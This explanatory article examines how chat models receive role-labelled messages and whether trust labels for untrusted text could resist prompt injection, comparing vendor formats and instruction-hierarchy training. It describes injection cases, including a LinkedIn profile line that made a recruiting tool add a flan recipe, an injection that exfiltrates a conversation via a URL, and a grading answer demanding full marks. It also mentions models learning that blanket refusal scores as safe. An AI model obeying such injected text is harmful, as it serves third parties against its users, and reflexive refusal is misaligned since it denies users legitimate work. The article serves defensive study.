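# Trust levels and untrusted-source roles in the message formats of chat models

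## How a chat model receives a conversation, and what is proposed

A chat model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a language model trained to reply to messages. The user sees a conversation with separate turns, but the model receives a single sequence of text in which each message starts with a label, called its role, for the kind of source it comes from. The usual roles are system, for standing instructions from whoever runs the service; user, for the person typing; assistant, for the model's own replies; and tool, for the results when the model runs a search, opens a file or queries a database.

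In early chat systems, one person talked with one model. Current systems also read web pages, emails and other people's documents, any of which can contain instructions that models sometimes follow. Some researchers and developers therefore want to extend the labels so that text from an untrusted source has its own mark. The mark might also include a level of authority or a setting for how far the model should believe the text.

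### From a list of messages to one sequence

A language model works on tokens, which are chunks of text, often words or parts of words, each with a number in a fixed vocabulary. *Inside the Prompt* (Yeung, 2026), an explainer from the security company HiddenLayer, splits "You are a helpful chatbot." into seven tokens, with two for "chatbot" and one for the full stop. The model computes a probability for every token that might come next, based on the tokens so far. Software picks one, adds it to the end and runs the model again.

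Suppose a recruiter uses an assistant, built on a chat model, that looks up candidates and writes to them. The software around the model, called its harness, builds the model's input, runs its tools and returns their results. It keeps the conversation as a list of entries, each with a role and some content. Here the list has four entries: the recruiting firm's instruction to write short, friendly emails; the recruiter's request to write to one candidate about an engineering job; the model's call to a tool that fetches profiles; and the text of the candidate's profile, returned by the tool.

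A fixed rule, the chat template, turns this list into one token sequence. It uses special tokens, which are vocabulary items that developers reserve for structure and that ordinary text should never produce. OpenAI's (2025) guide to the harmony format of its open-weight gpt-oss models gives the ID number of each special token, so a reader can follow the rendering step by step.

The sequence begins with a short system message in OpenAI's own wording, which includes details such as the current date. Token 200006 then opens a new message. The word "developer" follows, because harmony gives the builder of an application a separate role, just below system. Token 200008 ends this header and starts the content, which is the firm's instruction about short, friendly emails. Token 200007 closes the message. The recruiter's request comes next in the same format, with "user" in the header. The model's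 tool call follows under the assistant role, addressed to the profile tool by name. That message ends with a different token, 200012, at which the harness stops the model and fetches the profile. The harness then writes the profile into a new message, with the tool's name in place of the role. Finally, it adds only another opening token and the word "assistant", and the model continues from there with its reply.

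Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a documentation page for a widely used library of open models, warns that without the unfinished last message, a model may continue the user's message instead of answering it. Templates differ between models, even between two fine-tuned from the same base, and a model performs drastically worse with the wrong markers.

The firm's instruction and the candidate's profile are thus in the same sequence of tokens, separated by a few markers. *A Theory of Prompt Injection (and why you should study roles)* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) calls the result a "token soup", with the system prompt, the user's messages, the tool results and the model's own earlier reasoning all arriving through one channel. Apart from what training has left in its weights, the model has no other record, so if the harness rewrites one of the model's earlier replies, the model has only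 the rewritten version.

If the software is well built, the candidate cannot start a false message from the recruiter by typing the marker that opens a message into the profile. In the procedure Yeung describes, the harness first turns the content of each message into ordinary tokens and only then joins the messages with special tokens, so a typed marker becomes several ordinary tokens. *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025), a paper on training models to resist hostile text, builds on this property and assumes that no text can escape from its own message. The procedure does not address text that merely resembles a marker or sounds like another speaker, and the paper includes such imitations among the attacks it tests.

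The markers have no built-in effect. A base model, which has only been pre-trained on a large body of text, simply continues what it receives. Ye and colleagues recount that in 2020, a person who asked GPT-3 for the sum of one and one might get back a question about two and two. People worked around this by typing a speaker's name before each line, since the training text included dialogues in that form. In 2022, ChatGPT turned this technique into structural markers that software inserts and users cannot change.

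Markers acquire their effect in fine-tuning, when developers train the base model further on conversations formatted with the template. Developers score the model only on its predictions of assistant text, not user or tool text, so it has to use user and tool text without learning to produce it. They also include examples in which messages conflict, such as a user contradicting the system prompt, together with the reply they want. The model learns from these examples an instruction hierarchy, which is a ranking of roles that determines which instruction it should follow. The same sentence can then affect the model differently depending on the role it appears under. The reliability of this difference depends entirely on training, because no software enforces it once the tokens are inside the model.

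### Prompt injection

Suppose the candidate's profile contains, below the job history, an instruction for language models to include a flan recipe in any message they write. Neither the recruiter nor the firm asked for a recipe. If the assistant includes one in the email, it has followed a prompt injection, which is text from an untrusted source that causes a model to carry out instructions its user or developer did not give.

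The example comes from a real case, which The Daily Dot reported in October 2025 in *Can’t believe this actually works*. Cameron Mattis, an executive at the payments company Stripe, suspected that AI tools were writing the recruiting messages he received, so he put such a line into his LinkedIn profile. He soon received an email with a flan recipe in it. According to Mattis, the recruiter admitted that the message was genuine. The article attributes the result to the model treating the line as system-level guidance, but it does not describe how the recruiter's tool built its prompt. The tool may just as well have pasted the profile in beside the recruiter's own request. The trick still worked in May 2026, when Tom's Hardware reported on a LinkedIn user whose profile made recruiters' software write in Old English and address the user as "My Lord".

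Other injections do harm. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, a 2026 conference paper by Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, cites work by Nassi and colleagues (2025) in which an attacker could use an email invitation to locate the target, extract data and turn on a boiler.

Writers use the term "prompt injection" differently. Yeung applies it to a user who contradicts the system prompt and gets an answer that the developer had forbidden. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* reserves it for cases involving a third party, someone who is neither the user nor the AI. Chen and colleagues also assume an honest user and set aside users who try to break the rules themselves, which is usually called jailbreaking. The narrower usage matters for a proposal about labels. A label can record that the recruiter may give the assistant orders and the candidate may not. A user who asks for something forbidden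 already has the right label, and marking third-party text as untrusted will not stop that user. The two problems overlap when a user's message imitates the system prompt or the model's own words, and Ye and colleagues study both kinds of imitation together.

The usual measure of an attack is its attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts or tasks on which it achieves its goal. Chen and colleagues count a success whenever the response or action fulfils the attacker's aim, even if the agent also does what the user wanted. For example, an email with an excellent job pitch followed by the flan recipe the attacker wanted counts as a success.

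A model's attack success rate (ASR) can vary about fortyfold depending on the test and on what counts as a success, so a single figure is hard to interpret without knowing both. Before any defensive training, Meta's open-weight model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct had an ASR of 95.7% on AlpacaFarm, a set of simple instruction-following tasks, but only 14.7% on AgentDojo, where a model has to use tools. On WASP, a test of web navigation, the injection diverted the model in 20.2% of cases, but the attacker's full goal was achieved in only 2.4%.

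Whether the attacker can try again also matters. A static test uses a fixed set of injections, and developers may already have trained their models on similar ones. In an adaptive attack, the attacker refines the attack through repeated attempts against a particular defence. Ye and colleagues cite a test in which skilled people using adaptive attacks came close to a 100% ASR against leading models of late 2025, although the same models had near-perfect scores on standard benchmarks. Repeated attempts help an attacker even without refinement. If each attempt succeeds 1% of the time, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in a hundred attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

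### Three forms of the proposal

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) attributes much of the problem to models giving a developer's system prompt the same priority as text from users and third parties. The proposals to change the message format are based on the same diagnosis, but they differ in how much information the label should carry.

The simplest proposal adds one role for untrusted data, whose content the model should use as information and never obey. Chen and colleagues call theirs "input". In the recruiter's case, the firm's instruction would go under system, the request under user and the profile under input. A model with the right training would then treat the line about flan as part of the profile, much as a translator renders an order in a letter without carrying it out. *SecPO* (2026), a later defence that also uses an input role, allows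 the existing tool role to be used instead. Some developers have also wanted a dedicated role. A contributor to *Providing Context Injection-Safe*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, complained that the lack of a "documentation" or "retrieval" role had been an obvious oversight for over two years.

A more elaborate version replaces the single mark with several levels of trust. The recruiting firm's assistant may read a candidate's public profile, a colleague's notes on that candidate and the firm's written hiring policy. The notes should have more authority than the profile and less than the policy, which a division into trusted and untrusted cannot express. With graded levels, the harness would attach a privilege value, which is a rank or number, to each instruction at run time, and the model would follow the instruction with the higher value where two conflict. OpenAI's harmony format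 already ranks five fixed roles, in descending order system, developer, user, assistant and tool. A graded scheme could instead give any source any level and change it from one conversation to the next.

The most ambitious version has two settings for each source: authority, which is how far the model should follow the source's instructions, and credibility, which is how far it should believe the source's statements. A configurable "truth value" sets credibility. The two levels often differ. A payroll database should have no authority over the assistant, yet the assistant should believe its salary figures over the recruiter's memory. The recruiter has the authority to order an email but may be wrong about where the candidate went to university. The profile should have no authority, and it is decent evidence of where the candidate works but weaker evidence of how well. A single scale of trust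 would have to rank the database either above the recruiter, which is wrong for instructions, or below, which is wrong for salary figures.

Current roles were not designed for all their present uses. Ye and colleagues describe how the tool role was first used for the results of simple function calls and then came to hold everything an agent reads from outside. They say the same few labels now have to convey trust, likely threats, the model's persona and the style of text to produce.

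### The argument in six premises

The case for adding trust labels to the message format rests on six claims:

1. Models must read text that should not command them, and they sometimes obey it.
2. Existing roles do not mark such text clearly.
3. Developers can train a model to treat marked text as data.
4. The model will go by the marker and not by how the text sounds.
5. One ranking of roles can express the trust that matters.
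6. Whoever builds the prompt can label text correctly.

If all six hold, a format with such labels and a model trained to use them should protect users against prompt injection. The first is well established, and the other five are disputed.

The flan email is an example of premise 1. OpenAI gave premise 2 some support in the first version of its Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave (OpenAI, 2024). The spec described the user role as the place for input from end users or "a catch-all for data", which would put the recruiter's request and the candidate's profile under the same label.

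Premises 3 and 4 are easy to confuse. After training, a model may ignore every injection in a test because it has learned what injections usually look like. Its developers would wrongly conclude that it treats marked text as data. A candidate who worded the request for a recipe in an unfamiliar way could still get one, because the model never relied on the marker. Ye and colleagues argue that current models rely more on style than on markers.

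Anyone who wants separate settings for authority and credibility rejects premise 5, because they think a single ranking is not enough. A plain untrusted-data role and a scale of trust levels both depend on that premise.

Premise 6 is about the harness and the people who write it. Chen and colleagues state it as an assumption that the agent knows how trustworthy each input is and gives it the appropriate role. They think this holds in most cases where the untrusted parts are external content. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) calls the assumption circular, arguing that a system that could already identify potentially adversarial text would have solved the problem the label was for. Assigning roles also gets harder as the number of levels grows. With a single untrusted-data role, the recruiting firm's engineers only have to decide whether a public profile is outside text, but with a graded scheme they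 also have to decide how it ranks against a colleague's notes.

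## Where current formats put tool output and retrieved documents

Premise 2 is that existing roles do not clearly mark text the model should not obey. To check it, we can use developers' documentation and published templates to see what surrounds the same web page when it reaches the model in each format. In our example, the recruiter's assistant fetches the candidate's personal site, which has a career summary and, at the bottom, the line asking language models for a flan recipe.

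For open-weight models, the chat template is public and shows every marker. Anthropic and Google document only the request that a developer sends to their API, and neither publishes the rule its servers use to turn that request into tokens. A request may therefore put a retrieved page in a user message even though the model receives the page with a more specific marker.

### OpenAI's two formats

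In OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2024), the application, not the model, set the role of every message. The roles were defined mostly by who or what produced the message. Platform messages came from OpenAI, developer messages from the builder of the application, assistant messages from the model, and tool messages from a program, such as code execution or an API call. The user role was for input from end users, but it was also a catch-all for other data given to the model.

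Under these definitions, the candidate's page could have either of two roles. If the model called a browsing tool, the page came back as a tool message. If the harness fetched the page first and sent it with the recruiter's request, both went under the user label. The role given to a stranger's text therefore depended on which program fetched it and when.

By default, OpenAI's model was to treat attachments, tool output and anything in quotation marks, JSON, XML or YAML (the last three are common formats for structured data) as untrusted, whatever the role of the message. OpenAI strongly advised developers to put untrusted text in one of those three formats, because otherwise it could be extremely hard for the model to tell the text from the developer's instructions. The protection depended on the harness formatting the text correctly every time, for example by rewriting any quotation mark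 in the text that might end the quotation early. It also depended on the model behaving as described, and OpenAI had not yet used that version of the document for training. Later versions name a dedicated block for untrusted text.

OpenAI's harmony format marks a fetched page more clearly because it puts the tool's name where the role would go. If the tool is named fetch_page, the message header reads "functions.fetch_page to=assistant", followed by the name of a channel. Channels separate text meant for the user from the model's internal work. The message's content is the whole page, including the line about flan.

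A model trained on this format has enough information to tell the page from the request. But the header names the tool, not the author of the text. If fetch_page also opens the hiring policy on the firm's own site, the policy and the stranger's page have identical headers. The firm could define one tool for internal pages and another for public ones, but OpenAI gives all tool output the same rank.

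Harmony has no document role. A page that the harness retrieves before the model runs has no better place than it had in 2024, since the user role still typically represents "the input to the model". The nearest thing to a document format is the built-in browser tool, which numbers each page it displays. The tool's description includes instructions to cite pages by number and line and to quote no more than ten words directly, but it doesn't cover how far to trust what a page says.

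### Tool results inside user messages

In the format described in Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, a page retrieved by a tool returns to Claude in a `user` message, inside a `tool_result` block that also contains the ID of the tool call. The block can hold text, images, and nested `document` and `search_result` blocks. Anthropic contrasts this design with APIs that have a special `tool` or `function` role. Its own API has only `user` and `assistant` messages for the conversation, and puts tool results in `user` messages and tool calls in `assistant` messages.

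The stranger's page and the recruiter's request have the same role and differ only in block type. The request is a text block, even if the developer sends it as a plain string, which Anthropic's *Messages* describes as shorthand for a single text block. According to Anthropic's *Mitigate jailbreaks and prompt injections*, training has made Claude skeptical of instructions inside tool results. Anthropic tells developers not to put their own instructions there, because Claude may ignore them or flag them as a possible injection. It gives no figures, but the warning suggests that the block type already partly serves as an untrusted-data role.

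Anthropic asks developers to supply the remaining information in words, by stating in the tool's description or the result itself what the content is and where it came from (for example, the body of an email from an unknown sender). It recommends writing the result as JSON, with separate fields for the source and the text. In the recruiter's case, one field might read "public web page" and the next would hold the page. This shows the model where the page came from, but in ordinary words, and the developer chooses the wording, so it can differ between applications.

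Google's older interface, generateContent, works much like Anthropic's. In Google's *Function calling with the Gemini API*, the developer returns a function's result as a functionResponse part inside a message with the role user. Google's *Interactions API* dates the general release of the new standard interface to June 2026 and describes the old one as legacy but fully supported. Çevik and Schmid explain in *Interactions API* that the new interface replaces roles with typed steps, one for each action, such as user_input, thought, function_call or model_output.

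The candidate's page would now go back as a function_result, with no user role around it. The code in Schmid's *Gemini Interactions API Quick Start* sends fields for the type, the tool's name, the call ID and the result. Google's reference documentation, *Gemini Interactions API*, adds only an error flag. Results from Google's own tools have further types, including one for web searches and one for searches of stored files. The request therefore distinguishes between a person's words, results from a developer's tools and results from Google's tools, which is more than the old roles did, but it has no field for authority or credibility.

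Google's search results include a signature, a short code computed from data so that software can detect changes. This field resembles a record of provenance, and Google's servers use it for validation. The developer's own function results have no such field, so it would not cover the candidate's page.

### Open-weight templates

The chat template for Qwen, Alibaba's family of open-weight models, puts the page in a user turn in the token sequence. Qwen's *Key Concepts* describes a format with three roles: system, user and assistant. When the harness passes the template a message with the role `tool`, the template opens a user turn, inserts the page between opening and closing `tool_response` tags, and ends the turn. Consecutive results share one user turn. Only the tags distinguish the candidate's page from something the recruiter typed.

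One agent program departed from this arrangement by sending Qwen its tool results under a role named tool. According to *Fix tool result format*, the developer's note on the repair, the model had never seen that role in training, so it ignored the results and kept making the same call. The developer found the mismatch by comparing the program's tokens with those from a widely used server for open models. This is a single diagnosis, but it suggests that a new role can make a model perform worse until developers train the model on it.

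Placing tool output under the user role also complicates the template. Qwen3's template drops reasoning from earlier tasks but keeps reasoning from the current one. Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3's Chat Template Teaches Us* describes how the template must search backwards for the last user turn that was not tool output to find where the current task began. The template can do this because it still has the original list of messages, while the model has only the tags.

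A harness may also use a role that the template does not support. *buun Qwen3.6 chat template*, a community rewrite of a Qwen template, lists this as a former cause of crashes. The rewrite avoids the crash by changing unknown roles to user, which is less safe than crashing when the role is a security label. If the recruiting firm's engineers had labelled the candidate's page "untrusted", the template would have delivered it under the recruiter's own label, with no error to alert them.

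Llama 3.1 and Mistral's models keep tool output out of the user's turn. Meta's template for Llama 3.1 gives it a separate role, named "ipython" after a tool for running Python code. Mistral's templates enclose tool results in a pair of special tokens, outside the pair that encloses the user's instructions. Google's Gemma 3 has only user and model turns. Its template puts even the system prompt at the start of the first user turn, and a developer who wants to show the model a web page has to put it in a user turn too. Qwen also places such a page in a turn labelled as the user's.

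### Templates with a place for documents

IBM's Granite 3.3 has a document role. If the harness passes a list of documents, the template writes each one as a separate message before the conversation, with "document" and an ID number in the header. The complaint on the developer forum about a missing "documentation" role does not apply to every model.

IBM designed the role for answering questions from documents, not for resisting hostile ones. If the developer supplies no system message, the template adds a default one that tells the model to keep strictly to the facts in the documents and to tell the user if they do not contain the answer. This tells the model to accept the figure even if the candidate's site exaggerates the size of a team. The default message does not tell the model to ignore requests in the documents, such as a request for a recipe.

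Granite 4.0 drops the separate role and lists the documents inside the system message, between tags, with the same instruction to keep to their facts. This puts the candidate's page in the message that normally carries the model's most authoritative instructions.

Cohere's template for its Command R model also puts documents in a system turn. It numbers them and includes instructions for the model to pick the relevant ones and cite them in its answer. The template for the later Command R7B instead presents documents as tool output. Since no tool call has taken place, it inserts a made-up call to a tool named "direct-injected-document" into the model's own turn. The documents follow as the result of that call, between special tokens for tool results but still within a system turn.

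A format can give documents their own place and instruct the model to believe or cite them without instructing it to disregard any instructions they contain. In the proposal's terms, the Granite and Cohere templates address a document's credibility but leave its authority to training.

### How much the choice of role matters

A developer whose format has no document role has to choose one of the existing roles for retrieved documents. Estévez (2025), in *Where You Inject Matters*, measured how this choice affects an attack, in a small test for the security company NCC Group. OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini had to answer a user's question from supplied context that included an injection. The injection told the model to summarise the conversation, encode the summary and print it as part of a web address. An attempt succeeded if the model printed an address containing information from the conversation.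 Estévez ran the same attack 100 times in each of three roles.

The attack succeeded in 86 of 100 runs in the system role, 92 of 100 in the assistant role and 52 of 100 in the user role. Chance could easily explain the six-point difference between the system and assistant roles, but not the gap of at least 34 points between either role and the user role. The test covered one model, one system prompt and one injection, so the size of the gap may differ with others.

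Estévez attributes the result to training that teaches models to give different message types different levels of privilege. This explains why the attack worked better from the system role than from the user role, but not why it worked most often from the assistant role. OpenAI's harmony format ranks assistant below user, so if the model had followed that ranking, the attack should have worked least often from the assistant role. Perhaps a model tends to continue a plan that appears in its own earlier words, but the experiment was not designed to test this.

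The result matters for retrieved documents because, according to Estévez, developers frequently add context as assistant or even system messages. Estévez recommends confining untrusted text to the user role, and suggests that model developers add a "data" role and train for it. OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* also tells builders to pass untrusted text through user messages. Developer messages take precedence over user messages, so untrusted text in a developer message gives an attacker the most control.

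Anthropic instead advises putting third-party content only in tool results, and never in a system prompt or a plain text block from the user. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Estévez did not test the tool role and the OpenAI passage compares user messages only with developer messages. Both show that the user role is a better place for this content than the roles above it, but not that it is better than the tool role, which OpenAI ranks lower. The user role also gives weak protection, since an attack there still works in 52% of runs.

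### Text with no proper place

Anthropic's advice is easy to follow when the model has called a tool, but much untrusted text arrives in other ways. Tool results in Anthropic's format and function results in Google's must include the ID of the matching call. A document supplied at the start has no matching call, so a developer who wants to label it as a tool result has to invent one, as Cohere's template does.

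Pasted text is the most common case. The recruiter might copy the candidate's whole page into the chat and ask for a summary. The whole message then has the user label, which is correct for the recruiter's question but wrong for the line about flan. The harness can't reliably separate the two unless the recruiter marks where the page begins and ends. The documentation for OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own machines, counts attachments and pasted logs or code as untrusted content. It warns that injections can reach even an agent that accepts messages only from its owner.

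When a model has to judge a text, the text is both the main input and a possible attack. Suppose the recruiting firm uses a model to grade candidates' written answers, and one answer contains an instruction to award full marks. The answer is neither a request from the firm nor the result of a tool call. The same problem arises in Anthropic's example of a screen for injections, where a small model receives a tool's output and decides whether it contains instructions aimed at the assistant. The example puts the output between tags in a plain user message, followed by the question about it, although Anthropic tells developers to avoid this placement for third-party content.

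The example restricts the small model's reply to true or false, so an injection cannot make it send an email or reveal a secret. But the injection could still change the verdict, which in a screening system would let the attack through to the main model. In grading, changing the verdict is the attacker's only goal.

Messages between agents pose a different problem. The firm might have one agent read candidates' pages and another write the emails. The first agent's summary is model output, but the second agent did not write it, so the assistant role would be misleading. Estévez's 92% figure is another reason to avoid that role. The user role would present the summary as a request from the recruiter. If the second agent calls the first as a tool, the summary can go in a tool message, but it then has the same label as a raw web page. The summary may also restate an instruction from the page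 in the first agent's words.

OpenAI recommends restricting what such a message can contain. The first agent could fill in fixed fields, such as a job title chosen from a list and a number of years of experience, so the second would never receive free text that could contain an instruction. This works for facts that the engineers anticipated, but it would lose the details that make a recruiting email personal. OpenAI also cautions that structured fields and isolation reduce the risk without removing it.

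Stored memory has the same problem across conversations. An assistant that keeps notes has to insert them into each new conversation, and neither harmony nor Qwen's format has a role for memory. If the harness puts the notes in the system prompt, a note that the assistant made while reading the candidate's page later has the same authority as the firm's own instructions. If it puts them in a user message, they appear to be the recruiter's words. A note may also mix the recruiter's real preferences with claims from the page, so no single label fits all of it.

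Premise 2 is therefore largely right about pasted text, answers being graded, agents' messages and memory. It is weaker for tool output, which most of these formats mark in some way, although the mark shows how the text arrived rather than who wrote it.

### The formats compared

| Format | Place of tool output | Place of documents | Explicit trust marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Model Spec of May 2024 | Tool message | User message, or quoted text in any message | Quotation marks, JSON, XML or YAML signal untrusted data |
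| OpenAI, harmony | Separate message with the tool's name as its role | No separate place | None beyond the fixed ranking of roles |
| Anthropic | Tool_result block in a user message | Document or search_result block, which can go inside a tool result | No field; training and the developer's description |
| Google, generateContent | FunctionResponse part in a user message | No separate role | None |
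| Google, Interactions API | Function_result step | Separate result type for Google's file search | None; signatures on some built-in results are for Google's servers |
| Qwen3 | User turn, between tags | No separate place | None |
| Llama 3.1 | Separate "ipython" role | No separate place | None |
| Gemma 3 | User turn, as the developer writes it | User turn | None |
| Mistral | Between special tokens for tool results | No separate place | None |
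| Granite 3.3 | Tool message | Separate document role | None; the default system message tells the model to keep to the documents' facts |
| Command R7B | System turn, between special tokens | Result of an invented tool call | None |

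## What it means for one role to outrank another

A marker between the candidate's page and the recruiter's request offers protection only if the model treats the two differently. Developers usually describe the difference they want as a ranking of roles, with system at the top, tool at the bottom and a rule that the higher role takes precedence. This rule settles conflicts between instructions, but it doesn't obviously cover the line about flan, which contradicts nothing that the recruiter or the firm wrote.

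### A formal definition

Kariyappa and Suh (2026), in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, a paper from the chipmaker NVIDIA, define the ranking precisely. Every message m has a privilege level ℓ(m), and the levels form a single order, where ≻ means "outranks" and history is the earlier conversation:

system ≻ user ≻ history ≻ tool

A context C is the list of messages in time order. Each message m in C has an instruction component, ψ_I(m, C), which is the behaviour it calls for, and a data component, ψ_D(m, C), which is content the model processes without acting on it. Either component can be empty. An instruction can be a directive to do something or a constraint on what the model may do.

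Both components depend on the rest of the context. In the paper's example, a system prompt forbids sharing project details outside the company, and an outsider emails to ask when the next model will come out. If the user has asked for a summary of new emails, the email is only data, and the assistant reports the question. If the user has asked the assistant to respond to new emails, the same email, in the same role, carries a directive to reply with the release date. That directive conflicts with the system prompt, so the assistant should not give the date.

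To find out what the model should do, collect all the non-empty instruction components into a set I(C), each with the level of the message it came from. The active instructions are then

A(C) = I(C) \ { i : some j in I(C) has ℓ(j) ≻ ℓ(i) and conflicts with i }

An instruction stays active unless a higher-ranked one conflicts with it, and a response complies if it satisfies every instruction in A(C). A message's authority therefore determines both whether its instructions enter the set and which other instructions they can then remove.

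Nobody told the assistant to leave recipes out. If "conflict" meant only contradiction, the assistant would be right to follow the flan line and include a recipe, even though the line has the lowest rank. Kariyappa and Suh avoid this by also counting as a conflict any action outside the scope that higher-ranked parties have authorised. The recruiter authorised an email about an engineering job, so including a recipe counts as a conflict.

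This clause provides much of the defense against prompt injection, since a careful attacker can avoid contradicting anyone. But role labels don't specify the scope, so the model has to infer it from the recruiter's request.

### OpenAI's levels of authority

OpenAI has described tool output both as the lowest rank and as having no rank. Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, summarised the order in the 2024 document as platform, developer, user, tool, although the same document told the model to treat instructions in tool output as information. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) gives a similar order and tells the model to follow lower-priority instructions only when they do not conflict with higher-priority constraints. Read literally, that rule would allow the model to follow the flan line, because the line conflicts with no higher-priority constraint.

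The Model Spec itself is stricter. In the version of October 2025, OpenAI (2025) gave every instruction one of these levels:

1. Root: fixed rules in the Spec and its detailed policies, mostly prohibitions, which no message can override.
2. System: rules that OpenAI sets in the Spec or in system messages.
3. Developer: instructions from the builder of the application.
4. User: instructions from the end user.
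5. Guideline: defaults that context alone can override. A request to talk like a realistic pirate, for example, overrides the default against swearing.
6. No authority: assistant and tool messages, along with quoted or untrusted text, images and other media in any message.

The model first gathers candidate instructions from the Spec and from unquoted plain text in system, developer and user messages. It then drops any that conflict with the wording or intent of a higher-level instruction, any that a later message at the same level replaces, and any that look like mistakes. Tool output and quoted text become candidates only if a higher-level instruction "delegates authority" to them. The flan line is therefore excluded at the first step, even if it contradicts no other instruction.

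Under the Spec's rules, the assistant's own earlier messages have no authority either, so an attacker should gain nothing by getting text into the assistant role. In contrast, Kariyappa and Suh rank history above tool, and OpenAI's harmony format ranks assistant above tool.

The current Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes it as a reorganisation around five values, starting with faithfulness to human intent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared it with the old text and found the chain of command "fundamentally unchanged". Third-party manipulation is now a separate risk category.

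The new version also has a section on memories and other context. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German trade report, preferences that the model infers from context may never override explicit instructions at the same or a higher level. This partly settles where stored memory ranks. If the assistant has inferred from old conversations that the recruiter likes long emails, the firm's instruction to keep them short still takes precedence.

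### The untrusted_text block

The Spec also describes something close to the label the proposal asks for. A message's content can be a sequence of chunks, each of which can be ordinary text, untrusted text, or media such as images. One user message could then hold the recruiter's question as ordinary text and the pasted page as untrusted text. The page would have no authority, even though it arrived in the recruiter's own message.

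It is less clear whether developers can use the `untrusted_text` block. In the October 2025 version of the Spec, OpenAI warned that some definitions might describe options still under development, and referred developers to the API documentation for what was available. The harmony format has no such block.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the Model Spec leaves such details open because internal token formats can change while the intended behaviour stays the same. That is reasonable for a statement of intent, but a developer who wants to label a web page needs the format. Without the block, the developer has to fall back on quoting the text or sending it as tool output.

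### Claude's constitution

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, reaches a similar result without a strict ranking. Claude takes instructions from Anthropic, operators (the businesses that build on Claude) and users. Anthropic usually gets the most trust and users the least, but an operator cannot direct Claude against users' basic interests. Documents, search results and tool results are not among these parties, so Claude should treat any instructions in them as information. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should not follow them directly, but should consider that the email contains them when deciding what to do for the user.

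Mowshowitz contrasts the rules of action in OpenAI's Spec with the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution. The two also differ more narrowly in how they treat third-party text. OpenAI allows a user to give a file authority, while under Anthropic's approach a file never has authority and serves only as evidence of what the user wants.

### Training a model to follow the ranking

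Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 on such a ranking in 2024. For compatible instructions, they split one request into parts, placed the parts at different levels and trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request. For conflicting instructions, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked one. The model became more resistant to attacks, including types left out of the training. As a simplification, they treated every instruction in web pages and tool results as conflicting, so the model learned to follow none of them.

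OpenAI's later training set, IH-Challenge, uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own replies and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. In its March 2026 announcement, OpenAI lists several ways this can go wrong. A model may break a rule because the rule is too complicated, which has nothing to do with rank. A second model acting as judge may score the reply wrongly. The model may also learn that refusing everything is safe.

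The tasks are therefore simple. A message in a higher role sets a rule, such as answering only "Yes" or "No", and a message in a lower role is written to make the model break it. A short Python script checks whether the reply follows the rule, so no judge is needed. OpenAI also chose the tasks so that no single trick, such as always refusing, earns a high score on all of them.

OpenAI calls the resulting model GPT-5 Mini-R and compares it with GPT-5 Mini. Higher scores are better throughout:

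| Test | GPT-5 Mini | GPT-5 Mini-R |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict between system and user | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Conflict between developer and user | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| Conflict between system and developer | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| TensorTrust, user attacks on a developer's rule | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| Avoiding needless refusals, IH-Challenge | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| Avoiding needless refusals, TensorTrust | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Win rate in chat against OpenAI's older o1 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
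| Preference score | 0.46 | 0.40 |

The gains are large where the user is the lower-ranked party, but there is no gain between system and developer. OpenAI lists the last two rows under the heading "No capability regressions", which overstates the result. Scores on science and mathematics questions held steady, but the model became somewhat less preferred in conversation.

To help against prompt injection, training on these small conflicts must carry over to hostile text in tool output. OpenAI tested this on CyberSecEval 2, a public benchmark, and on an internal benchmark modelled on an attack against an older version of Atlas, its web browser. In one example, the user wants the next event in a calendar, and a tool result contains a malicious instruction. GPT-5 Mini prints "ACCESS GRANTED", while GPT-5 Mini-R, the trained model, names the event. GPT-5 Mini-R did better on both benchmarks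 and substantially better on the internal one, but OpenAI's announcement gives no figures for either.

The internal test was also static rather than adaptive. As OpenAI describes the format, the lower-ranked message in every IH-Challenge task is an attempt to make the model break an explicit rule, but the flan line breaks no rule. A model could become very good at these tasks without learning to notice that a request is merely outside what the user asked for.

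### Whether models follow the ranking

In tests from early 2025, models did not reliably follow the higher-ranked instruction. Zhang and colleagues (2025) built IHEval, a benchmark of 3,538 examples in which instructions of different rank either agree or conflict. Every model they tested did much worse when the instructions conflicted, and the best open-weight model resolved only 48% of the conflicts correctly. Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Control Illusion*, tested six models on simple formatting conflicts and found that placing one instruction in the system message and the other in the user message did not reliably determine which one the model followed. The models favoured certain kinds of constraint regardless of the role each appeared in. Appeals to social authority, such as expertise, influenced the models more reliably than the roles did.

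Newer models resist attacks better. Gemma-4-31B-IT, an open-weight model from Google released in 2026, had an attack success rate of 3.69% on AgentDojo before Kariyappa and Suh added any defence.

Long conversations are still a problem. Kariyappa and Suh lengthened IHEval by inserting zero, four or eight harmless exchanges between the system's instruction and the user message that conflicts with it. At each length they ran 541 examples with rules about output, such as word counts and forbidden words, and 1,860 safety examples, in which the user tries to extract a protected string or gain access. They used a model to read the reasoning behind each failure and find the step where it went wrong. The tested model can overlook or misstate the instruction, notice both instructions and choose the wrong one, or decide correctly in its reasoning and then write a reply that breaks the rule.

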